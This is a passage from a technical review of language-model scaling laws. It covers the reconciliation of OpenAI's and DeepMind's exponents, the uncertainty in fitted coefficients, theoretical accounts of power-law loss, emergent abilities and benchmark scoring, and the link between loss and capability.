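OpenAI left embeddings out of its parameter counts, and Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed that this raises the exponent for the best model size when models are small. The number of embedding parameters grows in proportion to a model's width, while the number of other parameters grows with roughly the cube of the width if depth rises in step. In a very small model, nearly all the parameters are embeddings, so the total grows only as the cube root of the count OpenAI used. The size term then behaves as if its exponent were α/3, and the exponent for the best model size rises from β/(α+β) to β/(α/3 + β), or from 0.51 to 0.76 with the refitted values.

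Embeddings make up most of the parameters in OpenAI's smallest models and a small share in its largest. Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to simulate training runs over that range, counting only non-embedding parameters. They got an exponent of 0.74 with the formula's original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, compared with OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

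Their simulation also explains most of the gap in the compute exponents. When they left out embeddings and fitted a power law with no floor, DeepMind's formula produced an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, not far from OpenAI's unadjusted 0.057. OpenAI's and DeepMind's exponents therefore describe much the same curve, measured in different ways and over different ranges.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) copied OpenAI's set-up as closely as they could, then changed it step by step, using over 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table shows the exponent for the best model size on two collections of web text.

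| Set-up | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of OpenAI's | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Also count the output layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no decline | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The first row should be compared with 0.88, OpenAI's exponent before its team adjusted for batch size and arrived at 0.73.

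The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10 per cent for the largest of these models and 90 per cent for the smallest. Warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises gradually. OpenAI's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which is longer than the best run would have been at small budgets. Small models needed extra tokens to get through it, so the best model size looked too small at low budgets and the trend looked too steep. The last step set the learning rate, the batch size and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size. With all these changes, the trend predicted Chinchilla's size to within 15 per cent.

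Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to OpenAI's failure to match the learning-rate decline to the length of each run. Neither reanalysis supports this explanation. In the experiments by Porian and colleagues, matching the decline moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the final set-up reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate. Pearce and Song also found only a small effect. A declining rate lowers the loss, especially in larger runs, but has little effect on the best split of compute between model size and data.

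The two groups differ over the warm-up. Pearce and Song can account for OpenAI's 0.73 by how parameters were counted alone, whereas Porian's team got 0.72 by restoring both the old count and the long warm-up. Porian's evidence is probably stronger, since those experiments used about a thousand times as much compute and tested the warm-up directly. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that the counting method was enough to explain the difference in Transformers only two layers deep. The exponent was 0.74 without embeddings, and the split between model size and data was close to even with them. The other factors may matter more in deeper models.

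### How far the splitting advice can be trusted

DeepMind's parameter counts are ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues recalculated the sizes of 50 models from their published dimensions, and the standard formula never gave the published size. The difference averaged 7.4 per cent and reached 15.2 per cent. The recommended ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter whichever count they used.

They then distorted the parameter counts to see which errors would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the recommended ratio but left it constant as compute grew. Random errors mostly widened the uncertainty. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters made the ratio rise or fall with compute, because 40 million parameters, for example, is nearly all of DeepMind's smallest model but a negligible part of its largest. Stretching or compressing the range of model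 sizes also made the ratio vary with compute.

Schaeffer's team concluded that the advice withstands sizeable errors, which seems fair. The loss curve was less robust in the same test. When they added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 and E from 1.57 to 1.90. With β at its refitted value, that range of α would put the compute exponent between 0.13 and 0.21.

Errors in the split between parameters and tokens also waste little compute, because loss changes slowly near the optimum. Meta used DeepMind's fixed-budget method to plan Llama 3. According to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, the method recommends about 60 per cent more tokens than a fit of the full formula to the same runs, yet following it would waste only 6.5 per cent of the training compute, or about $1.4 million. The same comparison on DeepMind's runs shows 38 per cent wasted, or 12.5 per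 cent after removing badly placed runs. Even 38 per cent is only a factor of 1.6 in compute, which hardly matters to a projection that spans several orders of magnitude.

### What the runs leave undetermined

Many later studies trained all their models at one or a few fixed ratios of tokens to parameters. This is a sensible way to build models but a poor way to measure the formula. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, the formula becomes

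L = E + A/N^α + B/(20N)^β

When α and β are nearly equal, the last two terms shrink together as N grows, so the runs determine only their sum. A fit with a large A and a small B matches the runs as well as one with a small A and a large B, but the two give different predictions for a model trained at 200 tokens per parameter.

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, devised a test of whether a set of training runs covers enough different ratios of tokens to parameters. Of 24 published designs, 11 passed, including DeepMind's, which had ratios from 0.04 to 341. Most of the failures were fairly mild, and passing does not guarantee accurate coefficients. In the team's own experiments, on models with 5 to 77 million parameters, sets of runs with varied ratios gave better predictions for unseen models in 97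 per cent of comparisons.

DeepMind's design passes, but the fitted values still depend on which runs are included. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* includes refits that use only the 217 runs below 10²¹ FLOP. These give E between 1.83 and 1.91 and β between 0.41 and 0.46, depending on how the method weights errors. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also reports that the best-fit values change with the range of runs chosen, and warns that ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this. The standard error of 0.03 for E is therefore probably too small. Even 0.03 is about a fifth of the 0.14 nats of reducible loss that the refit predicts at 10²⁴ FLOP.

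The formula itself may also be wrong. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law studies by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), lists the choice of equation among the things that can change a study's conclusions. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compares the standard formula with two flexible regressions that assume no particular formula. On DeepMind runs held back from the fit, the regressions had roughly half the formula's error. On the paper's own small models, the formula's errors were 30 to 40 times as large as the regressions'. But flexible regressions are unreliable outside the range of their data, so they don't give forecasters a better curve to extend.

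Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tried a smaller change. The standard formula adds a size term and a data term, which implies that the benefit of extra data is the same for a small model as for a large one. The team, at Meta, found that it is larger for large models, and added one exponent, k, to allow for this:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, this is DeepMind's formula. The team fitted both versions to 134 of its own runs and to Farseer, a public set of 404 runs, holding back the largest runs for testing.

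On the team's own runs, the standard formula fitted almost perfectly inside the range of the data (an R² of 0.99), but its predictions for the most distant runs, at about 10²² FLOP, were off by 5.2 per cent on average, compared with 0.7 per cent for the new formula. A 5 per cent error is serious because, according to the refitted DeepMind formula, going from 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP lowers the loss by only 7 per cent. But the two formulas were about equally accurate on DeepMind's original runs, so the evidence against the standard formula depends on which runs are used.

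The Farseer runs are more troubling for long projections. The two formulas predicted the most distant runs about equally well, with errors of 2.5 and 2.3 per cent, although one has a floor of 0.45 nats and the other 0.03. None of the runs came near the point where the loss levels off, so the data determine the total loss but cannot separate a constant floor from a part that falls slowly. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the floor is close to zero.

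The choice of formula also changes the compute exponent. Both formulas give the same rule for the best split of compute between model size and training data, so the compute exponent in the new formula is k × αβ/(α+β).

| Runs and method | E | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, original fit | 1.69 | 0.155 |
| DeepMind's, refit | 1.82 | 0.178 |
| DeepMind's below 10²¹ FLOP, refits | 1.83–1.91 | 0.18–0.20 |
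| DeepMind's, neural-network regression | not comparable | 0.16 |
| Meta team's, standard formula | 1.75 | 0.16 |
| Meta team's, with k | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Farseer, standard formula | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Farseer, with k | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Floors are comparable only within one set of runs, where a higher floor tends to go with a larger exponent. A forecaster who takes the exponent from one study and the floor from another will therefore get a curve that fits neither study's data.

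The new formula also complicates the advice on how to split compute between parameters and tokens. On the Farseer data, the two versions differ by a factor of about ten in the best ratio of tokens to parameters at ten times the compute of the largest runs. As compute grows, the best ratio falls on the Farseer data but rises on the team's own runs. The figure of about 20 tokens per parameter is therefore well supported for DeepMind's data and range of compute, but it may not hold for every text dataset.

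### Other data and newer designs

DeepSeek's researchers found that the best split of compute between model size and training data depended on the dataset. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* lists their exponents for model size as 0.45 on an early version of their own data, 0.52 on a later version and 0.58 on OpenWebText2. The researchers attributed the differences to data quality and concluded that with cleaner text, more of any extra compute should go into a larger model. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on OpenWebText2 and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated text, since that dataset holds only about 30 billion tokens. Data quality may well matter, but these experiments do not isolate its effect.

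Design changes can have a larger effect. One study of models that handle both images and text, also listed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found an exponent for model size of 0.53 for ordinary models and 0.36 for a mixture-of-experts version, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. With 100 times the compute, the optimal ordinary model would be 11 times as large, while the optimal mixture-of-experts model would be only five times as large and trained on correspondingly more data. Among text models from the Allen Institute for AI, the exponent was 0.46 for a Transformer, 0.49 for a hybrid and 0.55 for a recurrent design.

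These exponents describe how to split compute between model size and training data, so they can't be used to tell whether newer designs have a different loss curve. DeepSeek's largest models now use a mixture of experts, and anyone who applies Chinchilla's fitted values to them in a projection is assuming that a curve measured on the ordinary Transformers of 2022 still holds.

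## Why loss might follow a power law

A good fit is limited evidence that the exponent will stay the same beyond the range tested. A theory of what sets the exponent could give forecasters a better reason to expect that, or some idea of when the exponent will change. Researchers have proposed several such theories since 2020, but have tested most of them on problems much simpler than predicting text.

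### The data-manifold account

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats training as approximating an unknown smooth function. If the right prediction depends on d quantities, each possible input can be represented as a point in a d-dimensional cube. The model divides this cube into small cells of side length s and fits a linear approximation inside each one.

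The number of cells is s^(−d). If each cell uses a fixed number of parameters, N grows in proportion to the number of cells, so s shrinks as N^(−1/d). Inside a cell, the straight-line approximation misses only the curvature of the function, which gives an error proportional to s². Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, and so with s⁴. Putting these steps together gives

L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

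Halving the sides of the cells cuts the reducible loss to a sixteenth. This takes four times as many parameters if d is 2 and 4,096 times as many if d is 12, so the scaling exponent is 2 in two dimensions and 1/3 in twelve.

The raw inputs to a language model have far more than 12 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan assume that a network maps them onto a much smaller set of features that matter for the prediction. The mapped inputs then lie on a surface called the data manifold, whose intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions along it. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of two even though it takes up three-dimensional space.

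*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to training data. The distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of examples. This distance takes the place of the cell size in the argument, so the data exponent is also about 4/d. When data are abundant relative to the model's size and only sampling noise remains, the data exponent is 1 for any dataset. Bahri and colleagues consider the first case closer to how developers train real networks.

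The manifold account gives a reason to expect a power law to hold over a wide range of model sizes. With d = 12, making the cells a tenth as wide takes 10¹² times as many parameters. If the function stays smooth over that tenfold change in resolution, the same exponent should hold across twelve orders of magnitude in model size.

Sharma and Kaplan also suggested that the power law could fail if data ran short, if the loss neared its irreducible level, or if the data manifold were much thinner in some dimensions than in others, like a pancake. Only very large models could resolve the thin dimensions, and the exponent would fall once they did. If the manifold's effective dimension, d, rose from 12 to 16, halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the parameters instead of 8, and this change could not have been predicted from the results of smaller models.

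Artificial tests supported the account. Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and measured d separately, using the distances between the small networks' internal activations. The scaling exponents were close to 4/d. The exponents for simple image classifiers also matched on one standard dataset, though Bahri and colleagues found the relation less clear in their own tests.

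For language, the match is poor. OpenAI's parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. They considered this consistent with the theory because 4/d is strictly a lower bound, and the exponent can be larger if the function has a simple structure. But forecasters cannot predict the exponent from a lower bound alone. The comparison also used an exponent from a fit with no floor, whereas the theory describes the reducible loss. The refitted DeepMind exponent of 0.35, which comes from a fit with a floor, implies a d of only 11 or 12. The true gap may be even larger, since the method for measuring d becomes unreliable above about 20 and usually underestimates d.

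### The quantization account

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that models learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, such as a fact or a method for continuing a number sequence. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most often used quanta first. The paper also assumes that frequency of use follows a power law, so the k-th most used quantum helps predict a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

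Suppose that learning the relevant skill lowers the loss on a token from b to a. A model with the n most common skills then has a loss of a, plus (b − a) times the share of tokens that need a rarer skill. Adding up the frequencies of all the rarer skills gives a share roughly proportional to n^(−α), so

L − a ∝ n^(−α)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the exponent for model size is α. If a model also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, rarer skills require more text, and the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is smaller than α.

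If α is 0.35, for example, the most common skill helps with 29 per cent of tokens, the second with 11 per cent and the hundredth with 0.06 per cent. The table also uses some invented figures: a token has a loss of 3.8 nats without the right skill and 1.8 nats with it, and each skill takes 100,000 parameters and 1,000 examples to learn.

| Skills learned | Tokens that need a missing skill | Loss (nats) | Parameters needed | Training tokens needed |
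|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.5% | 2.13 | 10 million | 1.7 million |
| 1,000 | 7.4% | 1.95 | 100 million | 39 million |
| 10,000 | 3.3% | 1.87 | 1 billion | 870 million |
| 100,000 | 1.5% | 1.83 | 10 billion | 19 billion |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned multiplies the reducible loss by 0.45. The average loss falls smoothly even though the model learns each individual skill all at once. Learning ten times as many skills requires ten times as many parameters but 22 times as many training tokens.

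The exponents published for language models conflict with this last prediction. If α is 0.35, the data exponent should be 0.26, but the refit of DeepMind's runs gives 0.37. OpenAI's data exponent (0.095) was also larger than its parameter exponent (0.076). Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they treat parameters and data as separate limits, whereas in practice larger networks also learn more from each example.

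They tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 sub-tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned the sub-tasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell as a power law. For language, they used Pythia, a family of openly available models. Its parameter exponent of 0.083 implies that skill frequencies should fall with a slope of −1.08 on log-log axes. To estimate the real slope, they grouped 10,000 tokens by how each would change the parameters of a small Pythia model in training. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the theory, but the measurement is too imprecise to be strong evidence for it.

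The loss on most individual tokens fell gradually across several model sizes. Michaud's team suggests that these tokens depend on many skills at once, but concedes that a smooth learning process might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a model in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. This model appears to include the quantization account as a special case.

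The quantization account supports extrapolating with the same exponent only if the skills that no model has yet learned follow the same frequency pattern as those already learned. Nobody has measured how often those unlearned skills are needed to predict text.

### Predicting an exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the data exponent for real text from measured properties of that text. They started from the observation that the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance t between them, roughly as t^(−w). In a dataset of D tokens, sampling noise hides any link weaker than about D^(−1/2), so a model can use context only up to a distance that grows as D^(1/(2w)). As the context grows to length t, the reducible part of the uncertainty about the next token falls as t^(−u).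 Substituting the usable distance for t gives a data exponent of u/(2w).

The prediction closely matched the loss curves of small GPT-2-style and Llama-style models on two datasets, one of short AI-written stories and one of Wikipedia articles. The team adjusted nothing to fit those curves. However, they estimated u from the losses of trained models, because long contexts are too varied to count directly, so the prediction was not fully independent of the networks. The prediction also applies only when data are the bottleneck, and it assumes that the network quickly learns the patterns within its usable context, an assumption the team expects to fail for shallow networks.

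This is probably the best evidence that the exponent reflects the structure of the text. The value of u was 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia, so it differs even between two collections of English text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives neural scaling from the power law in word frequencies, given several further assumptions, but does not explain why the uncertainty in language follows a power law.

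### Scaling laws on random graphs

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* shows that loss can follow a power law even when the data contain no power law. The data were random walks on a graph of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links placed at random. Each step of a walk went to a neighbouring point, with all neighbours equally likely, and a two-layer Transformer learned to predict the next point as if it were a token. The reducible loss fell as a power law in both the number of parameters and the amount of data. Power laws fit the results better than exponential curves did, with squared errors about 7 times smaller for parameters and 24 times smaller for data.

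The same study then used data that increasingly resembled language. One dataset reproduced only the frequencies of adjacent token pairs in web text, and others came from small Transformers trained on web text.

| Training data for a two-layer Transformer | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on a random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text with realistic token pairs only | 0.98 | 0.55 |
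| Text from a one-layer Transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer Transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Web text, standard parameterisation | 0.35 | 0.51 |

These results do not refute the quantization account for language, because different mechanisms can produce similar curves. But they mean that a power law in the loss is not evidence of a power law in the frequency of skills. The paper also suggests that the manifold account does not apply, since tokens are discrete and form no obvious surface. This objection seems less decisive, because Sharma and Kaplan located the manifold in the network's internal activations, which vary continuously.

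The paper tentatively offers optimisation as an alternative explanation. Larger models reach a lower loss in the same number of training steps, perhaps because good solutions are easier to find. Training often fails to find the better solutions that small models have the capacity for. In principle, then, using the best training method for each model size might remove the power law in model size.

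The web-text results also suggest that the training method affects the exponent. The parameter exponent was 0.35 with the standard parameterisation and 0.50 with one that adjusts the initial parameters and learning rates as models get wider. But the runs also differed in batch size and context length, so the parameterisation may not explain the whole difference.

### Which part of the loss scales

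Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, questioned whether the loss as a whole follows a power law. (Cross-entropy is the technical name for the loss.) They ranked the tokens in the vocabulary by the probability a model gave them and recorded the rank of the correct one. The loss then splits exactly into three terms:

loss = error-entropy + self-alignment − confidence

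Error-entropy measures how widely the rank of the correct token varies, and is zero if the correct token always ranks first. Self-alignment measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often the correct token appears at each rank. Confidence reflects the overall size of the probabilities the model gives correct tokens.

Across 32 models spanning five orders of magnitude in size, error-entropy was the only component of the loss that consistently followed a power law. It made up nearly 90 per cent of the loss in small models and a declining share in larger ones. If the other components do not improve with size, the total loss will fall more slowly than a power law fitted to small models implies, and forecasts based on that fit will be too optimistic.

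The evidence is suggestive at best. Over all 32 models, the power law had an R² of 0.86 for error-entropy and 0.84 for total loss on Wikipedia, and 0.90 and 0.87 on a collection of web text. The fits also left out an irreducible loss, which could produce the same slowdown.

### When the slope changes

On all of these accounts, the exponent depends on the kind of data and how the model learns from it. When Bahri and colleagues added random noise to images, the data exponent changed markedly, but it stayed the same when they merged the image categories into broader ones. The design of the network may matter less, since OpenAI found similar exponents for Transformers and an older design, the LSTM. A developer who changes the source of text or the training method therefore needs to measure the exponent again, and it could be higher or lower.

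Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula in which the slope can change. With one break it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/m)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the input that grows, such as data or compute, y is the loss or another measure of performance, and a is the limit y approaches as x grows. The last factor is close to 1 when x is far below m, so the exponent is c₀ there, and it changes to c₀ + c₁ when x is far above m. This change is called a break, and a small f makes it sharp. Each further break adds another factor of the same form, so with enough breaks the formula can fit almost any smooth curve.

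Caballero's team trained small Transformers to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp break in the scaling curve at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points at about 415 examples or more, so more runs at smaller sizes would not have helped. No known method can predict the curve past a sharp break that lies well beyond the largest run.

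Pretraining loss has been much easier to predict than performance on four-digit addition. The team tested how well different formulas predicted the losses of five language models, with 17 million to 1.1 billion parameters, as training data grew. Typical errors on the held-out losses were 0.03 to 0.17 per cent for an ordinary power law with a floor and 0.04 to 0.10 per cent for the formula with a break. Allowing for a break made little practical difference over that range.

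## Benchmark evidence on whether lower loss means greater capability

Arithmetic was one of the first skills that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of cases in which the smaller models of a family scored no better than chance on a test and a larger one scored far above it. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted these abilities, even though loss fell smoothly as the models grew. If most useful abilities arrive this way, an economist can use a scaling law to predict that the next model will be better, but not what work it will be able to do.

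### Sudden jumps in test scores

| Ability | Model family | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gaining from written-out steps on mathematics problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling apart the senses of a word (Word in Context) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

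Each figure is the training compute of the smallest model that clearly had the ability. The real threshold may be lower, because each family contains few models. GPT-3, for example, had no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

The last row shows that a flat curve need not be a permanent limit. GPT-3 and Chinchilla both scored at chance on Word in Context, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was at fault and proposed a different one. Google then trained PaLM, which kept the basic design but used several times as much compute, and it scored above chance.

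Wei and colleagues thought the thresholds could change. One group found that training on written instructions helped only models of about 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different type. Better data can also lower a threshold.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

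| Accuracy per token | Loss on these tokens (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The model improves a good deal between the first two rows, but a researcher who gives credit only for perfect answers would hardly notice. On a test with 100 questions, the model in the first row would usually score zero. The same researcher would see the score rise from 35 to 90 per cent between the last two rows.

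Schaeffer's team tested this explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they required the whole answer to be right, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump with model size. When they instead counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, the same outputs improved steadily. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right slightly more often than chance.

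"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that produced many of the claimed cases of abilities appearing suddenly as models grow. More than 92 per cent of those cases relied on one of two measures. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. This percentage is limited evidence that the measures cause the jumps, because they are also among the most common ways to score a test. The experiment on Google's LaMDA models is better evidence, because the jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when the team scored the probability the model gave to each option instead of only its top choice.

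Wei's team had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved with model size even among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they noted that the loss did not predict the model size at which scores would rise.

Even with this reply, benchmark scores remain hard to forecast. A forecaster could extrapolate the accuracy per token and raise it to the tenth power to predict the score on ten-token answers, but this assumes that errors within an answer are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not. The calculation also magnifies small mistakes in the extrapolated accuracy. If the true accuracy is 95 per cent and the forecast is 90, the forecaster expects the model to get 35 per cent of answers right, and it gets 60 per cent.

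Users also often need the whole answer to be right. An invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. For such work, the strict score matters to buyers, so smooth underlying progress can still abruptly change what is worth buying. The reply shows that many jumps have an ordinary cause, but not that economic effects will be gradual.

Some jumps may have nothing to do with scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a Transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. In experiments by Michaud and colleagues, networks also learned individual sub-tasks abruptly. Both studies used artificial tasks, so they show that real jumps are possible but not how common they are in ordinary use.

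### Predicting scores from smaller models

Developers want to know a model's test scores before they pay to train it. In a well-known early example, described in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI extrapolated some of the model's results from much smaller runs. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, list this among the attempts to predict scores directly from parameters, data or compute, a relation that often proved noisy.

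Many later studies use two steps. The first is an ordinary scaling law from compute to loss. The second is a separate curve from loss to the score on each task, for example

y = a × e^(cx) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss on a fixed set of text, and the researchers fit a, b and c to small models. This works better because models with the same loss tend to get the same score, even if one is larger and the other has trained on more text. Some developers, including Meta for Llama 3, replace the general loss with the loss on the task itself.

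Errors in predicting loss carry over into predictions of capability. The two fits to DeepMind's training runs give losses that differ by 0.10 nats at 10²⁷ FLOP. The original fit puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.06 nats below Gopher's, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. If scores kept rising at that rate, a difference of 0.10 nats would correspond to about 13 points on MMLU, but two models are too few to establish that they would.

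Ruan and colleagues (2024) compared existing models from many families instead of training new ones. This approach, called observational scaling, covers far more models than one laboratory could train. According to the summary in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), Ruan's team converted benchmark scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, and found the combination of scores that accounts for most of the variation between models. This combination rose with the logarithm of training compute. However, the slope of that relationship does not isolate the effect of extra compute, because the families also differ in data and design, and a developer with more compute may well have better data too.

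Lourie and colleagues took 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether scores followed a simple curve as the loss fell. They did so on only 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. To compare models trained on different collections, researchers need to measure loss on the same text, and Lourie's team tried both web text and computer code. On a test of answering questions in conversation, which of two training collections looked better depended on whether the team measured loss on web text or on code.

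The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of runs and could differ in others. When Lourie's team compared results on ten tasks with those from a second study, a test of common-sense questions had an irregular curve in the first study and a regular one in the second. A reading test that showed a trend in the first study appeared to have none in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some irregular tasks would probably look regular with more models or a better test.

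Economic projections also depend more on average performance across many tasks than on any single score, and averages are usually steadier. But forecasters must at some point specify which tasks AI can do, and an average is not enough to determine that.

### When loss and capability come apart

The link between loss and benchmark scores is strongest when little else changes. A review, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), describes evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capability at the same loss, even if they differ in size, design and tokeniser. However, developers change their data with every generation and now follow pretraining with long periods of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

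In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed loss as a shared measure of AI progress. He published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's code. The data provide evidence both for and against his proposal. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and the later model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the progress in that period must have come after pretraining.

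Since then the opposite has happened. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The size of the break is uncertain, since other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between four and ten times, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Cotra and Denain work at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR later found no matching break in two indices that combine many capability tests. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, which the loss does not measure, but this is only a hypothesis.

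In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which according to Techkoll greatly improved the capability of Anthropic's models while barely changing their loss. A projection that uses compute to predict loss, and loss to predict capability, therefore leaves out one of the main causes of recent progress.

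### Bounded and unbounded measures

Whether AI progress seems to be slowing depends partly on the measure. Loss cannot fall below a minimum value, and a test score cannot exceed 100 per cent. Fogelson and colleagues call such measures bounded and contrast them with unbounded ones, which can keep growing.

Their own question is whether cheap models will catch up with the most expensive ones. Suppose that the leading developer's effective compute grows by a factor b each year and a poorer rival's by a smaller factor a. On a bounded measure both approach the same limit, so the gap between them eventually closes, however far apart their budgets are. On an unbounded measure the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C. At exactly that rate, the gap settles at a constant:

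log log(bᵗC₀) − log log(aᵗC₀) → log(log b / log a)

where C₀ is the compute they both start with and t is the number of years.

The same model can look very different on the two kinds of measure. If L is the reducible loss per token and T is the number of tokens in an answer, the chance that the whole answer is right is e^(−LT), as in the example of all-or-nothing scoring. When this chance is high, the error rate is close to L × T, so halving the error rate requires halving the reducible loss. With the exponent from DeepMind's original fit, that takes about 90 times the compute.

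Now suppose that a task consists of n independent steps and that the model fails each one with probability ε. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a required success rate q gives the longest task that the model can manage at that rate:

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

| Chance of failing a step | Score on a ten-step test | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
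| 10% | 35% | 7 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |

Each row represents a tenfold cut in the error rate. The test score rises by 55 points, then 9, then 1, so returns appear to have almost vanished, but the length of task a model can complete grows tenfold each time.

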